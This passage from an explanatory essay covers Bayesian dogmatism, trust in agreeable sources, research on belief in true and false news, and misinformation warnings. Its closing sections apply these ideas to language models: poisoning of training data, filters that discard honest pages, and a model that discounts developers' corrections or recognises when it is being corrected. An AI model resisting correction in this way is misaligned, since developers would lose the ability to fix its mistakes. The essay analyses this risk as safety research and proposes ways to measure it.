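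The reply doesn't cover evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. Suppose ten independent reports each count 2 to 1 against the treatment. The first lowers the doctor's confidence only from 99% to 98%. A doctor who still counts 98% as knowledge might dismiss the report and return to 99%. After doing this ten times, the doctor is still at 99%, though the ten reports together should have lowered that confidence to 9%. To avoid this, the doctor has to reject a step of Kripke's argument and let even apparently misleading evidence count.

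It also doesn't cover evidence that a person never sees. Kripke was concerned with what someone might decide in advance, and a person who decides today not to read the other side will never see the evidence that would have undermined their knowledge. The checking rule partly answers this. At 99%, with F at 10, further evidence is worth at most 0.1, so not looking for it can be sensible. But this depends on the stakes, and it doesn't justify ignoring a report the doctor has already read.

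### How trust in agreeable sources divides people

Doubting whoever disagrees is a milder form of dogmatism. It is reasonable up to a point, since people who think they are probably right should expect reliable sources to agree with them. But Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which sources are either perfectly reliable or random, shows that it can divide people who see the same evidence.

Suppose Anna is 80% sure that a new road will reduce traffic, and Ben is 80% sure that it won't. Both give each of two newspapers a 50% chance of being reliable. The Herald says that the road will reduce traffic, and the Courier says that it won't. The two statements cancel out, so neither reader changes their mind about the road. But Anna now gives the Herald a 53% chance of being reliable and the Courier 13%, while Ben gives the Courier 53% and the Herald 13%.

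The papers then disagree about whether a new school will succeed, which both readers had thought 50% likely. The Herald says it will, so Anna moves to 70% and Ben moves to 30%. Although both follow Bayes' rule exactly, they will split in the same way over every new question where the papers disagree and neither reader already has an opinion.

This happens only if the readers already disagree about something, expect a paper's reliability on roads to carry over to schools, and never find out who was right. If they see the school succeed, both will distrust the Courier. On the next such question, Anna will be 88% sure of the Herald's answer and Ben 72% sure. Unlike the learners in Henderson and Gebharter's study, Anna and Ben trusted both papers equally at first.

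A group of learners can go wrong more deeply by losing the ability to recognise a liar. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) models agents who talk about one another and form opinions from what they hear. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, explains that the agents try to work out how honest everyone is, themselves included, while also trying to look honest. They can use signs that sometimes accompany a lie, and they consider how well a claim fits what they already believe.

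*Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs* used this simulation to find out when agents stop heeding signs of credibility. Lies alone didn't have this effect, and agents with limited Bayesian reasoning could still learn about both the world and their sources. But when some agents also flattered others or promoted themselves, their listeners could learn to discount the signs, and then held on to false beliefs even when they received true information. These listeners recovered after moving to a group whose members had no motive to flatter or self-promote, even if they weren't always honest.

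Suppose, for example, that a flatterer hesitates before 30% of lies and never before a true statement. A listener who likes the flattery believes 50 of the lies, so they count about 15 hesitations before statements they think are true and will conclude that honest people often hesitate. The simulation shows that reasonable updating can lead to this state, but not how often it happens to people.

### Do people believe too much or too little?

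Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, argues that people are harder to fool than a long tradition has claimed. He reasons that a well-adapted species would not defer to harmful messages, and cites experiments in which people check claims against what they know and adjust their trust to a source's competence and benevolence. If he is right, people may reject good information more often than they accept bad information.

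Research on news gives this slight support. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People distinguished the two well, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations on average. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Among the 42,074 participants with individual data, 59% leaned towards scepticism and 35% towards credulity.

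People's politics affected how readily they believed a news story, but not how well they told true from false, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity. They were too sceptical of news that went against their side, but showed no reliable bias either way on news that favoured it. Anna and Ben would treat a newspaper they had come to doubt in roughly the same way.

The false stories in most of these studies came from fact-checking websites, so the size and even the direction of the bias may depend on how the stories were selected. In three studies, researchers instead collected headlines as they appeared and asked people to rate them soon after publication. These participants were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. Fact-checkers may tend to choose stories that already look doubtful, which would make false news seem easier to spot than it is.

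Other evidence also suggests that people tend to be credulous. In the bandit task from *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, people learned even from the informant who lied half the time. A reviewer accepted that this was not the best way to earn rewards, but doubted that it proved non-Bayesian learning, because the researchers had compared several versions of their own models with rather simple Bayesian ones. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes an analysis of 31 American studies, which found that people were more likely to call news true if it was familiar or suited their politics. Those who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false, but also tended to show more partisan bias.

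These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Readers can compare a headline's single claim with what they know, and they lean towards doubting it. The urn game and Enke's experiments contained no false claims to catch, and people believed too much because they didn't allow for what they hadn't seen. The same person can easily reject a true headline and also be misled by facts that are true but selectively presented.

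When most stories are true, readers also have more chances to reject a true story than to believe a false one. Suppose a reader rejects 30% of true stories and believes 20% of false ones. If 5 of every 100 stories they see are false, they will reject 28 or 29 true stories and believe one false one. Pfänder and Altay therefore suggest that getting people to accept more true news may do more good than getting them to reject more false news, although believing one false story can do more harm than rejecting several true ones.

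### What warnings do to true news

Campaigns against misinformation can add to people's excessive doubt. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared two remedies for false news on social media. Labeling particular headlines "Disputed" or "Rated false" reduced belief in those headlines without affecting belief in unlabeled ones. "Rated false" worked better. A general warning about misleading articles also reduced belief in true headlines, which *O, what a tangled web we weave* describes as distrust spilling over to real news.

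*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for judging news and media coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in the treatment groups saw two Facebook posts, then rated several true and false claims. In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points, but also lowered ratings of true claims by 0.11. News coverage that emphasised misinformation but left out how rare it is lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 and of true claims by 0.13.

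How much this matters depends on how much of what people read is false. If a point of error does equal harm whether people are doubting true claims or believing false ones, the American figures imply that the fact-check does more good than harm only where at least 23% of claims are false, and the news coverage only where at least 47% are. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false. No message did so in Poland, where the coverage without context made people worse at it. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant.

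The effects in the United States, good and bad, had disappeared a week later. One pair of posts is therefore unlikely to make anyone sceptical for long, but the study doesn't show what years of such messages would do.

More specific warnings seem to help. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which people witnessed an event and later heard false details about it. Telling them which details were false protected their memories better than telling them only that some were. A general warning gives readers a reason to discount everything, because they don't know which details to doubt.

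### Filters that remove the wrong documents

Developers who filter training data face the same base-rate problem. Suppose an attacker wrote 100 of the million documents in a collection, and a filter removes 90% of the attacker's documents and 1% of the honest ones. It will remove 90 planted documents and about 10,000 honest ones. If those honest documents are spread evenly across the collection, the model will lose little. But a filter that looks for unusual text might remove the only good pages on a rare disease.

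A filter that favours agreement can do worse. If nine websites copy the same mistake about the disease and one specialist clinic corrects it, the clinic is the outlier. Training could teach a model to make the same error. In the experiment with random tags, a source counted as reliable if its definitions agreed with the rest of the training data. On the web, that standard would count against the clinic for contradicting a popular mistake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison models in this way, because they are so widespread that they seem consistently supported. They think this danger, and a similar one from common prejudices, could outweigh the benefits of teaching models which sources to trust.

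### Should developers want a model that doubts its training data?

A model that resists planted text might also resist correction. Developers fix many of a model's mistakes by training it further, and these corrections, like attacks, contradict what the model has already learned. If a model gave corrections as little weight as the most suspicious doctor gives clinics' reports, fixing a mistake could take five times as many corrections.

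This kind of resistance could be hard to notice. The model in the tag experiment had memorised both sources' definitions equally well, but relied on one source's definitions more than the other's. A developer who checked only whether a model could repeat a corrected statement might wrongly conclude that the correction had worked. A better test would be to ask questions whose answers depend on the statement but don't repeat it.

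Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the safety concern that implicit meta-learning could lead models to absorb true facts about the world even when this doesn't improve performance in training. Those facts might include how developers train and test such models, and the researchers see this as a possible reason to remove that information from training data. They don't discuss resistance to correction, but a model that knew these facts might be able to recognise when it was being corrected.

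They also speculate that models could adopt principles of reasoning that are only described in the training data. Their example is functional decision theory, which encourages an agent to cooperate with others like itself. A model that adopted it might predict one text less accurately to make later texts easier to predict, in effect cooperating with its future copies. None of their experiments tests this.

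A model that is sensitive to sources could also be easier to correct. If developers have a tag that has always marked accurate text, putting it on corrections should make the model rely on them more. The tag would have to be hard to forge, like the special markers that Fan's group used.

A model's doubt should therefore be less of an obstacle when it depends on a document's source, which developers can record, than when it depends on whether the document agrees with the model's existing beliefs. In the second case, the model would be in the position of Anna and Ben, and would keep a false belief because it distrusted whatever contradicted it.

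Researchers could directly measure how much suspicion slows correction. They could teach several copies of a model the same falsehood, then correct it with identical documents that carry a reliable tag, an unreliable tag or no tag, and count how many documents each copy needs before its answers to related questions change. The difference might be small, as the effect of tags was in the original experiment, and it might grow with the size of the model, as that effect did.
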